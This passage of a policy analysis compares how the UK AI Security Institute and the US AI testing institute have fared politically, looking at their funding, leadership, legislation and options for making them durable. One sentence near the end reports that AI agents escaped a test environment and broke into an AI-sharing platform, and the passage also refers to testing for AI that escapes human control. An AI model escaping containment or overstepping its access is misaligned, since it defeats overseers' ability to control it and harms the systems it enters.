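Ministers have not explained why the institute still has no statutory basis. The most likely reason is that Labour put two proposals in one bill. Giving the institute a legal basis would have cost little and met little opposition. Imposing duties on AI companies was more contentious, and Kyle was already promising in December 2024 to avoid "over-regulation". Once ministers decided to rely on existing regulators instead, they had no bill in which to include the institute.

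A statute would also have limited the government's freedom. Moe expects politicians to insulate a body when they fear their successors, but Labour had just won a large majority and already controlled the institute. The government had little to gain from an arm's-length body that ministers could not easily direct or move.

In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the government would "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026). The statement was about AI risks in general and did not revive the promise to the institute.

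### From safety to security

Kyle renamed the institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Labour had been in office for seven months, and he had recently promised the institute more independence, so the change of party does not explain the new name well. Donald Trump had returned to the White House less than four weeks earlier, and his officials disliked both the word "safety" and anything they considered censorship. Kyle plausibly wanted to stay close to Washington, but he did not give that as a reason.

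In a written statement to Parliament on 24 February, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) argued that the new name better reflected what the team had always done, and that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counted as bias. In a letter the same day to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote more bluntly that the institute would not focus on these issues.

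The claim of continuity is only partly right. When Sunak's government launched the institute, it said the tests would cover social harms such as bias and misinformation as well as extreme risks such as losing control of AI. Kyle removed bias from the official remit, though it may have taken up little of the team's time.

He also added a team to study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, the interior ministry, while the institute more broadly examined how AI could enable fraud and child sexual abuse. He told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers had released them openly. He listed several security partners, including the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the part of Britain's defence research that stayed in the Ministry of Defence in 2001. In his letter, he described the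 work with the defence laboratory as already under way, so that work may predate the institute's new name.

The institute continued its research on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that might escape human control, although the word "security" does not obviously cover the last of these. Kyle told MPs that the danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. In October 2025 Lloyd still listed risks from autonomous systems among the institute's subjects. The British re-scoping was thus narrower than the American one that followed it by four months, when the commerce secretary told the US AI institute to oppose burdensome foreign rules.

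Kyle argued that Britain could not enjoy the economic benefits of AI without controlling its risks. He wrote that the capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months, and that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body. He said that bias still mattered, but that his department dealt with it through other programmes, such as a competition for ways to make AI systems fairer.

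The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI, objected to removing bias from the remit because harms to many people would go unexamined. Kyle's answer relied on other programmes in DSIT, and it has become less convincing now that the government has abolished DSIT and divided its work among several departments.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, was more worried about the defence partnership. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf, warned that advanced models have weaknesses that hackers can exploit and may reveal sensitive data used to train them. She feared that superficial tests "under the banner of security" would be used to declare such systems fit for military use before they were ready. She wanted evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry, whereas Kyle described the UK institute's work as based on those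 partnerships.

No published evidence shows that the institute has cleared an unsafe system for defence use. Khlaaf's point about the institute's dependence on companies is stronger, because the companies can refuse to provide their models.

### Burnham abolishes the parent department

Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer as Labour prime minister in July 2026. On 21 July, in his first days in office, he announced that he was abolishing DSIT, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). He gave science and innovation to the business department and digital services and online safety to the culture department. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the government, took over responsibility for the institute, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

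Burnham needed only an announcement to move the institute, whereas moving the American laboratories to a new parent agency in 1975 took an act of Congress. A week earlier, DSIT's permanent secretary, its most senior official, had described the institute in the department's annual report as the world's leading government team for AI safety and security research. The institute could continue even though this praise did not save the department.

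The reorganisation still caused disruption. Ball (2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*) quotes a consultant who had given up on getting any work done with the government before September or October, and reports fears that Burnham had spread AI policy too widely for anyone to keep track of it. In September three ministers admitted that some of DSIT's staff still did not know where they would work (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). Koopman does not say whether any of these staff belonged to the institute. The ministers placed the institute in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which includes the core of the Cabinet Office.

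The institute's website still places it in DSIT in the footer of the page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which the institute's directors sent in late November.

Britain and the United States both moved their institutes closer to the centre of power in the same year. Burnham published the change and named the responsible ministers, whereas much of what outsiders know about the White House's control comes from unnamed officials.

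### Money, staff and leaders

The table gives the main figures and appointments for each period.

| Period | Prime minister | Money announced | Staff and leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | Sunak; Starmer from July 2024 | £100 million for the taskforce | Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the taskforce |
| 2025 | Starmer | £240 million in the June Spending Review | The technical staff passed 100 by March 2026 |
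| First half of 2026 | Starmer | No new sum | Interim director Adam Beaumont; chief technology officer Jade Leung; Hogarth as chair |
| Second half of 2026 | Burnham | Part of a £500 million Budget package | Directors Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell; Leung as vice-chair |

Civil Service World's *Spending Review* gives the £240 million figure. In the review itself, the Treasury set most departments' investment budgets for the four years to 2029–30. If the institute's money covers the same four years, it comes to £60 million a year, or about $80 million.

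A multi-year settlement makes planning easier than an American appropriation does, but it is less secure than it looks because Parliament does not vote on the institute separately. In DSIT's memorandum on its spending plans (DSIT, 2026), AI was part of a budget heading that also covered broadband and the communications regulator. Ministers could move money between activities during the year. A minister who wanted to shrink the institute could probably do so without a vote that anyone would notice.

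The government has not said how much of the new Budget money the institute will get. The £500 million announced in November 2026 is for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

In its annual report, DSIT (2026) stated that the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. In October Narayan also said it had over a hundred technical experts, so the team does not seem to have shrunk much after the move, though such a round figure cannot rule out some losses.

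The leadership changed more. Earlier in 2026, the AI Security Institute listed Beaumont as interim director. He had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. By the end of November, the institute had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. Leung, who had helped set up the institute, was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She left both full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

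Leung can still advise the institute as vice-chair, so it has kept some of its early experience. But a vice-chair does not replace someone who runs technical work every day, and she has taken a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. Her departure also meant that the institute no longer shared its chief technology officer with Downing Street. The British institute had turnover at the top, as its US counterpart did, but it avoided the hurried reversals that the US institute went through.

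### Seventeen days without new models

The most serious interruption to the institute's work came from the United States. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. The companies restored access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). On 12 October the government said the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with the developers and the US government (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

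If a company had released a model during the 17-day delay, the institute would have lost its chance to find dangerous weaknesses before the release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute has no legal power to demand access. A British statute could require access from companies that sell AI in Britain, but it could not stop the US government from asking those companies to refuse. A change of president, as well as a change of prime minister, could therefore affect the institute's access.

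### Why it kept more than the US institute

Cross-party agreement could explain why the institute survived the handover of 2024, when Labour inherited a Conservative creation and immediately promised to strengthen it. In November 2026 Burnham told MPs that Sunak deserved credit for founding the institute, according to a transcript that the Labour MP Liam Byrne (2026) published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. But the studies of arm's-length bodies in Britain found that a change of governing party made almost no difference to their survival, so the institute might have lasted without any special agreement about AI. American opinion was not simply divided by party either, since Trump's commerce secretary kept a body founded under Biden and a Republican senator defended its reports.

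A prime minister's personal interest is a good explanation for the institute's founding and for recent events. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and he spoke directly to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind before his appearance in November. He plans to use the institute's work on technical standards when Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. But interest alone can't be enough, because the US AI institute published less once the White House took a closer interest in testing.

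The difference may be in what each leader wanted from the institute. Burnham is seeking an international agreement and benefits from public evidence of danger. At his request, the institute published a letter in which its directors warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. The letter shows that the institute can speak publicly about serious risks. But because it supported the case Burnham was already making, it doesn't show that the institute could publish a finding that embarrassed him.

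Larger early funding probably helped the UK institute survive. Its £100 million was roughly twelve times the US AI institute's reported first budget at 2023 exchange rates, which gave it a better chance to hire specialists and produce useful work before the first election. However, the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of political support, since Sunak funded the institute because he wanted it. A large budget did not save USAID, the American aid agency, in 2025.

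There is less evidence for pay flexibility. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing leading technical talent into government despite paying less than private companies. They link this to the Civil Service Commission's account of urgent specialist recruitment, which suggests that hiring speed may have mattered as well as pay. To test this, researchers would need pay and resignation figures for both institutes.

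Job security seems to have mattered more than pay in at least one period. British ministers attempted nothing like the American dismissals of probationary staff in early 2025, so the British institute was never tested in the same way.

Both the British and US AI institutes had links with the security services, so those links do not clearly distinguish the two cases. The British institute had an interim director from GCHQ and is now working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The US security agencies became rivals for part of the US institute's work, while Britain's have so far been partners more than rivals, perhaps because the UK institute was already the government's largest team for this work.

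Published work is the most promising of the remaining explanations. The institute released its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in the year to March 2026. It also offers Inspect, its software for testing AI models, for free. Other countries' institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. If Carpenter is right about reputation, users like these make a body harder to close. In an August job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, the AI Security Institute claimed to be the largest and best-funded team in its field, with direct lines to the prime minister's office. That is a recruiter's description, but it suggests how publication, money and access can reinforce one another.

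The US AI institute also published, but lost its freedom to do so after a decision made above it. Publication may therefore be partly a result of political support rather than a cause of it. The simplest explanation for the UK institute's survival may be that no British government since 2023 has wanted to weaken it. If so, it resembles the nuclear weapons laboratories, which have also lasted without facing a determined attempt to close them.

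Comparing the two institutes cannot show which explanation is right, because the British one had more money, a more sympathetic handover, steadier leadership and a more public role, and the two operate under different constitutions. The British institute has also faced only one change of governing party, to a party that supported it. A future government that regarded it as a burden on industry, or as Labour's creation, would be a much harder test.

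### Europe, Japan and Canada

A firmer legal basis can protect an institute's work, as the European AI Office shows. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the office by its own decision in 2024, much as the British and American governments set up their institutes. But the office's main tasks come from the EU's AI Act, which empowers the Commission to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate those models and impose fines. The office does much of this work.

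Removing those tasks would require the Commission to propose a change and the European Parliament and the member states' governments to agree to it. A new Commission president could more easily rename, reorganise or understaff the office, so the law protects the tasks better than it protects the office. The office also has enforcement powers that a testing institute lacks, which may bring it stronger opponents as well as stronger protection.

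The OECD lists the Japanese and Canadian institutes among those that followed the British model. Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside an existing public IT agency, and Canada announced its own that November. The prime ministers at the time, Fumio Kishida and Justin Trudeau, have both left office, but their immediate successors came from their own parties, so these handovers don't show how either institute would fare under a rival party.

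## Proposals for making a public AI body last

Bills and policy papers set out what a new body must do, what it may do and who would control it. Congress has not enacted any of the American proposals, so the only evidence of how well they would work is the record of other institutions. The US AI institute has no statute, and several members of Congress want to give it one. Others would put testing in a different department, have private auditors do it, or turn the institute into a regulator.

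### Codifying the institute at NIST

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act on 18 June 2026. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 a week later. The table compares the main text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), with the six parts of durability.

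| Part | What the bill provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A center within NIST that only Congress could abolish | The law expires after five years |
| Name | Center for AI Security and Innovation | One clause still uses the 2025 name |
| Mission | Tests of American and foreign systems, work on security, help with voluntary standards | Officials define which systems the center covers |
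| Money | Permission to spend $20 million a year, FY2027 to FY2032 | Congress must still appropriate it |
| Staff | A director, and up to 15 experts on special pay | The director has no fixed term |
| Freedom to publish | The director may publish evaluations | The director need not publish any |

The bill would mainly protect the institute's existence, because a commerce secretary could no longer close it by order. Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies created by statute had roughly half the yearly risk of being closed as those created by departmental order. The bill would also give the institute its fourth name, which would return its initials to CAISI.

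The bill would do least for publication. It lets the director release an evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate", so the silence in 2026 would have been lawful. The center also could not publish information from a company without the company's consent. That rule encourages companies to share secrets, but it is unclear whether the rule covers the center's own measurements of a company's model. If it does, a company could block an unwelcome result.

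The commerce secretary would appoint the director, who must have relevant experience. The bill doesn't restrict dismissal, so the secretary could replace directors as quickly as in April 2026. But it gives the director a right to take part in any White House process on AI policy and to send assessments directly to the president's security and science advisers. This would put in writing some of the access the institute now seems to have informally.

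Under the bill, no government could regulate companies using the information they provide, and the center could not make or enforce rules. These limits make the bill easier for companies to accept. According to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act*, the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, has endorsed the bill.

The $20 million is twice the institute's present budget but a quarter of the UK AI institute's. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know how much the center needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the limit of 15 on experts hired outside the normal civil service rules. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more money but did not want to endanger the bill, according to Roll Call's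 *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Another codification text, reproduced by Bill Sponsor, would have NIST set up the center only "subject to the availability of appropriations", so NIST would have no duty to create it if Congress provided no money. Obernolte's bill has no such condition and gives the secretary 60 days to set up the center, though the center would still need money to operate.

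### Where the bill stands

AIP lists no action on the bill since the committee vote, and the House has not passed it. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session of Congress ends on 3 January 2027. That would be the second failure in a row. Baksh (2025) reported in *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST* that Obernolte had also sponsored a bill to codify the institute in 2024.

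The unanimous vote shows that members of both parties on one committee accept the idea, but not that anyone who controls the House schedule considers it urgent. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. Senators from both parties had been negotiating a separate safety bill, but late that month Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled.

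Democrats will control both chambers from January, so they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor. In October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, who would normally become its chair, published a plan for dealing with catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Her support may matter more than that of the new House caucus on AI safety, which has seven Republicans among its 26 founding members (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*) but cannot schedule votes.

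Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and most bills will need some Republican votes in the Senate. Congress could partly avoid this problem by attaching the proposal to a bill the president needs. It passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which Obernolte's text would amend, as part of that year's defence bill. Trump vetoed the defence bill over other provisions, and Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021. Democratic appropriators could also give the institute more money without writing it into law, and ask it to resume its reports.

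Two years of divided government may protect the institute in the meantime, since Lewis found that termination is less likely when government is divided. But his finding is about closure, and the institute's troubles in 2026 concerned leadership and publication.

### Turning the institute into a regulator

By December 2026 some legislators were proposing to go well beyond voluntary testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would each put a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has revised her FRONTIER Act, which like Schiff's bill relies on independent organisations to do the checking. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two House Democrats and one Republican,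 would place government evaluators inside the companies.

A regulator could demand access to a company's next model even if the company had disliked the regulator's last result. Legal duties may also make a body harder to close. Greasley and Hanretty found that regulators in Britain were about half as likely to be closed in a given year as bodies that represent groups, although American legislators may behave differently.

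However, a body that can block a product will have stronger opponents than one that publishes the results of voluntary tests. The president could also easily fire its head, because *Trump v. Slaughter* probably prevents Congress from protecting the leaders of such a regulator from dismissal.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. If the Act became law on 1 July 2027, they would begin on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before the next inauguration. A new president could weaken the system before hospitals, banks and other users relied on it. Kennedy's Peace Corps, by contrast, already had hundreds of volunteers abroad when Congress debated its statute.

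These bills could also create a powerful office while specifying little about the office itself. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the July version of Trahan's bill, which Obernolte sponsored, gave most of the work to a new under secretary of commerce. A single line in the definitions created the post and let the commerce secretary fill it. The bill would put the under secretary's duties in statute but do little to protect the person carrying them out.

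### Using a laboratory or a contractor

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed putting an AI evaluation programme at DOE. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that they pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September. DOE has supercomputers, secure buildings and specialists in nuclear weapons, which would help with tests too sensitive for an ordinary office. It also has local supporters and allies on the committees that fund it.

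The programme would not automatically get that protection. House appropriators refused to fund DOE's new AI and quantum office, and the department could redirect the programme as it did the renewable energy laboratory. The proposal would therefore help most with staff and equipment. The programme might publish less, since working closely with weapons designers could lead it to classify more of its results.

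The government could instead set up an FFRDC for AI testing. Its staff would not be subject to civil service pay limits or presidential layoff orders. This would not be a new kind of institution for Commerce, because NIST already sponsors a cybersecurity FFRDC run by MITRE. But several private groups already test AI models, so the sponsor might struggle to show that no existing organisation could meet the need.

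An FFRDC would protect its staff better than its funding or mission. Its operator could sue the sponsor, which a unit within NIST could not do. But the atmospheric research center lost staff before its operator won a delay in court.

### Private auditors and industry fees

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Garcia and Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes dividing the work of evaluating AI systems between government and private firms. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors and assign them to companies. Companies now either test their own models or choose the outside tester, and a tester that hopes for more work has reason to be lenient. Companies that opted in would pay fees to support the auditors.

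Garcia and Siegel Singh made the proposal because they expect two Supreme Court rulings, *Slaughter* and *Loper Bright*, to weaken independent expertise within government. If a president removed the clearinghouse's staff, the auditing firms would still have their employees and could find other clients. The design therefore protects skills better than it protects any public body. A hostile administration could still stop accrediting auditors or accredit bad ones, and private firms might not have access to the classified knowledge needed for some weapons tests.

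Assigning the auditor makes an audit more independent, but because companies choose whether to opt in, one that expects a bad result can stay out. If most of the fees came from three companies, losing one could force auditors to dismiss staff. Compulsory fees would solve this problem but would need a law that companies are more likely to oppose.

Obernolte and Trahan combined several of these ideas in the Great American AI Act, a draft they published in June. According to the Office of Rep. Obernolte, the draft would codify the institute, authorize $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 and let it charge fees. The institute would also license the organisations that audit AI companies. The draft attracted opposition over another provision, which would have overridden some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Codification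 is easier to agree on than many of the measures legislators want to combine with it, as the British government's abandoned AI bill also suggests.

Fees protect a body from a missed appropriation only if the law lets it spend them without annual approval. They offer little protection from a president. The technology group 18F charged other agencies for its work, and its parent agency closed it anyway.

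### Longer funding and more sites

Congress could protect an AI body from late rescissions by giving it money that does not expire, as it normally does for DOE's Office of Science. The body could also build up a reserve. If it spent $20 million a year, a $5 million reserve would last three months. But members of Congress may see a large unspent balance as a reason to provide less the next year.

Opening several regional sites might win the body supporters in Congress, but only if the body were much larger. At Sandia's average salary, $20 million would pay about 138 people and leave nothing for computers. Four sites would then have about 34 employees each, too few to matter much to a state's economy and perhaps too few for a good testing team. The $100 million in Obernolte's withdrawn amendment is more than Ames National Laboratory spends. With that much money, a second site might be worth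 having, particularly near specialists who will not move to Washington.

### A British statute

An Act establishing the UK AI institute would give it less protection from abolition than a statute would give an American institute, because a British government with a majority could repeal the Act. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces Britain's official economic forecasts, is an example of how an Act could do more for publication.

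Britain's Conservative-led coalition set up the Office for Budget Responsibility in 2010. An Act passed the following year required the office to publish forecasts at least twice a year and gave it complete discretion over how to prepare them. The chancellor (the finance minister) cannot appoint or dismiss its leaders without the consent of a committee of MPs. Some of its forecasts have embarrassed the governments that paid for it. Labour extended the office's powers after winning the 2024 election.

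An Act on this model could require the UK AI institute to publish a yearly report on dangerous capabilities, and could give MPs a say in who runs the institute. Burnham or a successor could still move the institute to another department, but could not quietly stop the report. The comparison has limits, because economic forecasters can work mostly from government data while AI testers need models from companies. One successful body is also weak evidence, since many other British arm's-length bodies have closed.

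### Three bodies and three shocks

Three imaginary American bodies test AI, each with 60 staff and a budget of $20 million a year. A commerce secretary created the first by directive. Congress wrote the second into law as part of NIST, on the terms of Obernolte's bill. A university runs the third under contract, and a statute requires the government to maintain that body.

Each body faces the same three shocks, each in a different year: a president who wants to end AI testing takes office, Congress fails to agree on an appropriation, and the White House orders the body to stop publishing results. The table shows which part of durability fails in each case.

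| Shock | Unit created by directive | Codified NIST center | Contractor-run center with a statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile president | Existence: the secretary closes it | Staff: recent recruits and the director lose their jobs | Mission, then staff: the sponsor cancels projects and the university lays people off |
| No agreed appropriation | Money: work stops at once unless Congress passes a stopgap | Money: the same | Money: work continues until earlier funds run out |
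| Order to stop publishing | Freedom to publish | Freedom to publish | Freedom to publish, if the contract lets the sponsor approve reports |

Under the hostile president, the unit created by directive can lose all 60 staff within weeks. If half of the codified center's employees joined in the past year and are still on probation, the president can dismiss those 30 with few formalities, as DOE dismissed recent recruits in 2025. The center would survive with 30 staff, having lost its newest people regardless of what they worked on. At the contractor-run center, the sponsor might cancel half the projects, and the university might then lay off the 30 people who worked on them. That center would also survive with 30 staff, but without anyone who had worked on the unwanted subjects.

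A year without an agreed appropriation is less serious if Congress passes a stopgap, because all three bodies would continue at about the previous year's rate. If the codified center had received only $10 million the year before, it would get about that much again, despite its $20 million authorization. Even the armed forces spent the whole of FY2025 under a stopgap, for the first time, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Without a stopgap, the two federal bodies would have to send most of their staff home. The contractor-run center could keep operating for three months if its sponsor had already committed $5 million that remained unspent.

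The order to stop publishing would work against all three. Congress could change this by amending Obernolte's bill to say that the director "shall" publish evaluations instead of "may". It could require a public summary within 90 days of each test, unless a named official explained to Congress in writing why it had to stay secret. An administration could still avoid the duty by running no tests or by classifying them all, so Congress would also have to set a minimum number of public evaluations each year.

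Someone would have to enforce the duty. A hospital that wanted a missing report on an AI model would find it harder to sue than the miner who wanted a free X-ray, because the hospital would have to show that it had been denied something the law owed it. Congress could create a legal right to the reports, or enforce the duty itself through its committees and its control of the budget.

The unit created by directive would still benefit from a statute, because it is the only one of the three that a single official can close. But the codified and contractor-run centers would be more useful to the public if their founders gave as much attention to publication as to survival.

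### The case against making a body permanent now

AI is changing so quickly that Congress could protect the wrong institution. Obernolte's bill lists cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats among the risks to test, but does not name the loss of human control over AI systems. Less than a month after the committee approved the bill, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Smalley, the founders of the House caucus cited that breach as a reason for Congress to act.

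The committee had to revise the mandate even in the week between the bill's introduction and approval. Members added standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and tests of whether AI can carry out AI research by itself, according to the House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup*. A mandate written in 2023, when the institute began, would probably have left out much of this.

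Legislators do not agree on what kind of body they need. If Congress later adopts licensing, a center built around voluntary agreements could be an obstacle, because its staff and allies might defend the older approach. Private auditors may also prove better at some tests. A weak statute might let members of Congress put off harder decisions while claiming that they had dealt with AI.

These are good reasons not to fix the list of tests in law, but weaker reasons to leave the institute without a statute. Specialists deciding whether to join can see that it had three heads in 2026 and could close at any time. A team that breaks up before Congress decides is hard to rebuild afterward. The national laboratories also show that a permanent institution can change its work.

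A broad mandate also makes it easier to change an institution's scope. Obernolte's bill lets officials decide which AI systems the center covers and update the definition as technology changes. A later administration could use the same power to leave out systems it did not want tested. Congress could reduce this risk by keeping the subjects flexible but setting the procedures in law, such as how often the center must publish and who has to explain a refusal.

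Obernolte's bill deals with uncertainty through a sunset clause, which ends the law five years after it takes effect. If it took effect on 1 February 2027, it would end on 1 February 2032, after only one presidential election. Congress would have to review the center's work, and a badly designed center would not last for decades by default.

However, a sunset reverses the protection a statute normally gives. With the invented figures used earlier, a body has a 0.936 chance of surviving when the House, the Senate and the president must all agree to close it, but only a 0.216 chance when all three must agree to renew it. A commerce secretary could keep the center going by executive decision after the law expired, as happens now. But staff would know the expiry date, and some would probably leave before it.

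A planned end date may matter less than this suggests, since it made no clear difference in Boin and colleagues' small sample of New Deal bodies.

A review clause is a milder alternative. It requires someone to examine the body by a set date but lets the body continue if Congress does nothing. Obernolte's bill has a similar provision for a study of whether to move the center or make it a separate agency, but the secretary may choose not to carry it out. Congress could make that study compulsory, assign it to GAO and schedule it for the year after a presidential election, when a new administration is choosing its priorities. It could also let the list of required tests expire every two years while the center continued. The center would then have to justify its current work regularly without risking closure each time.
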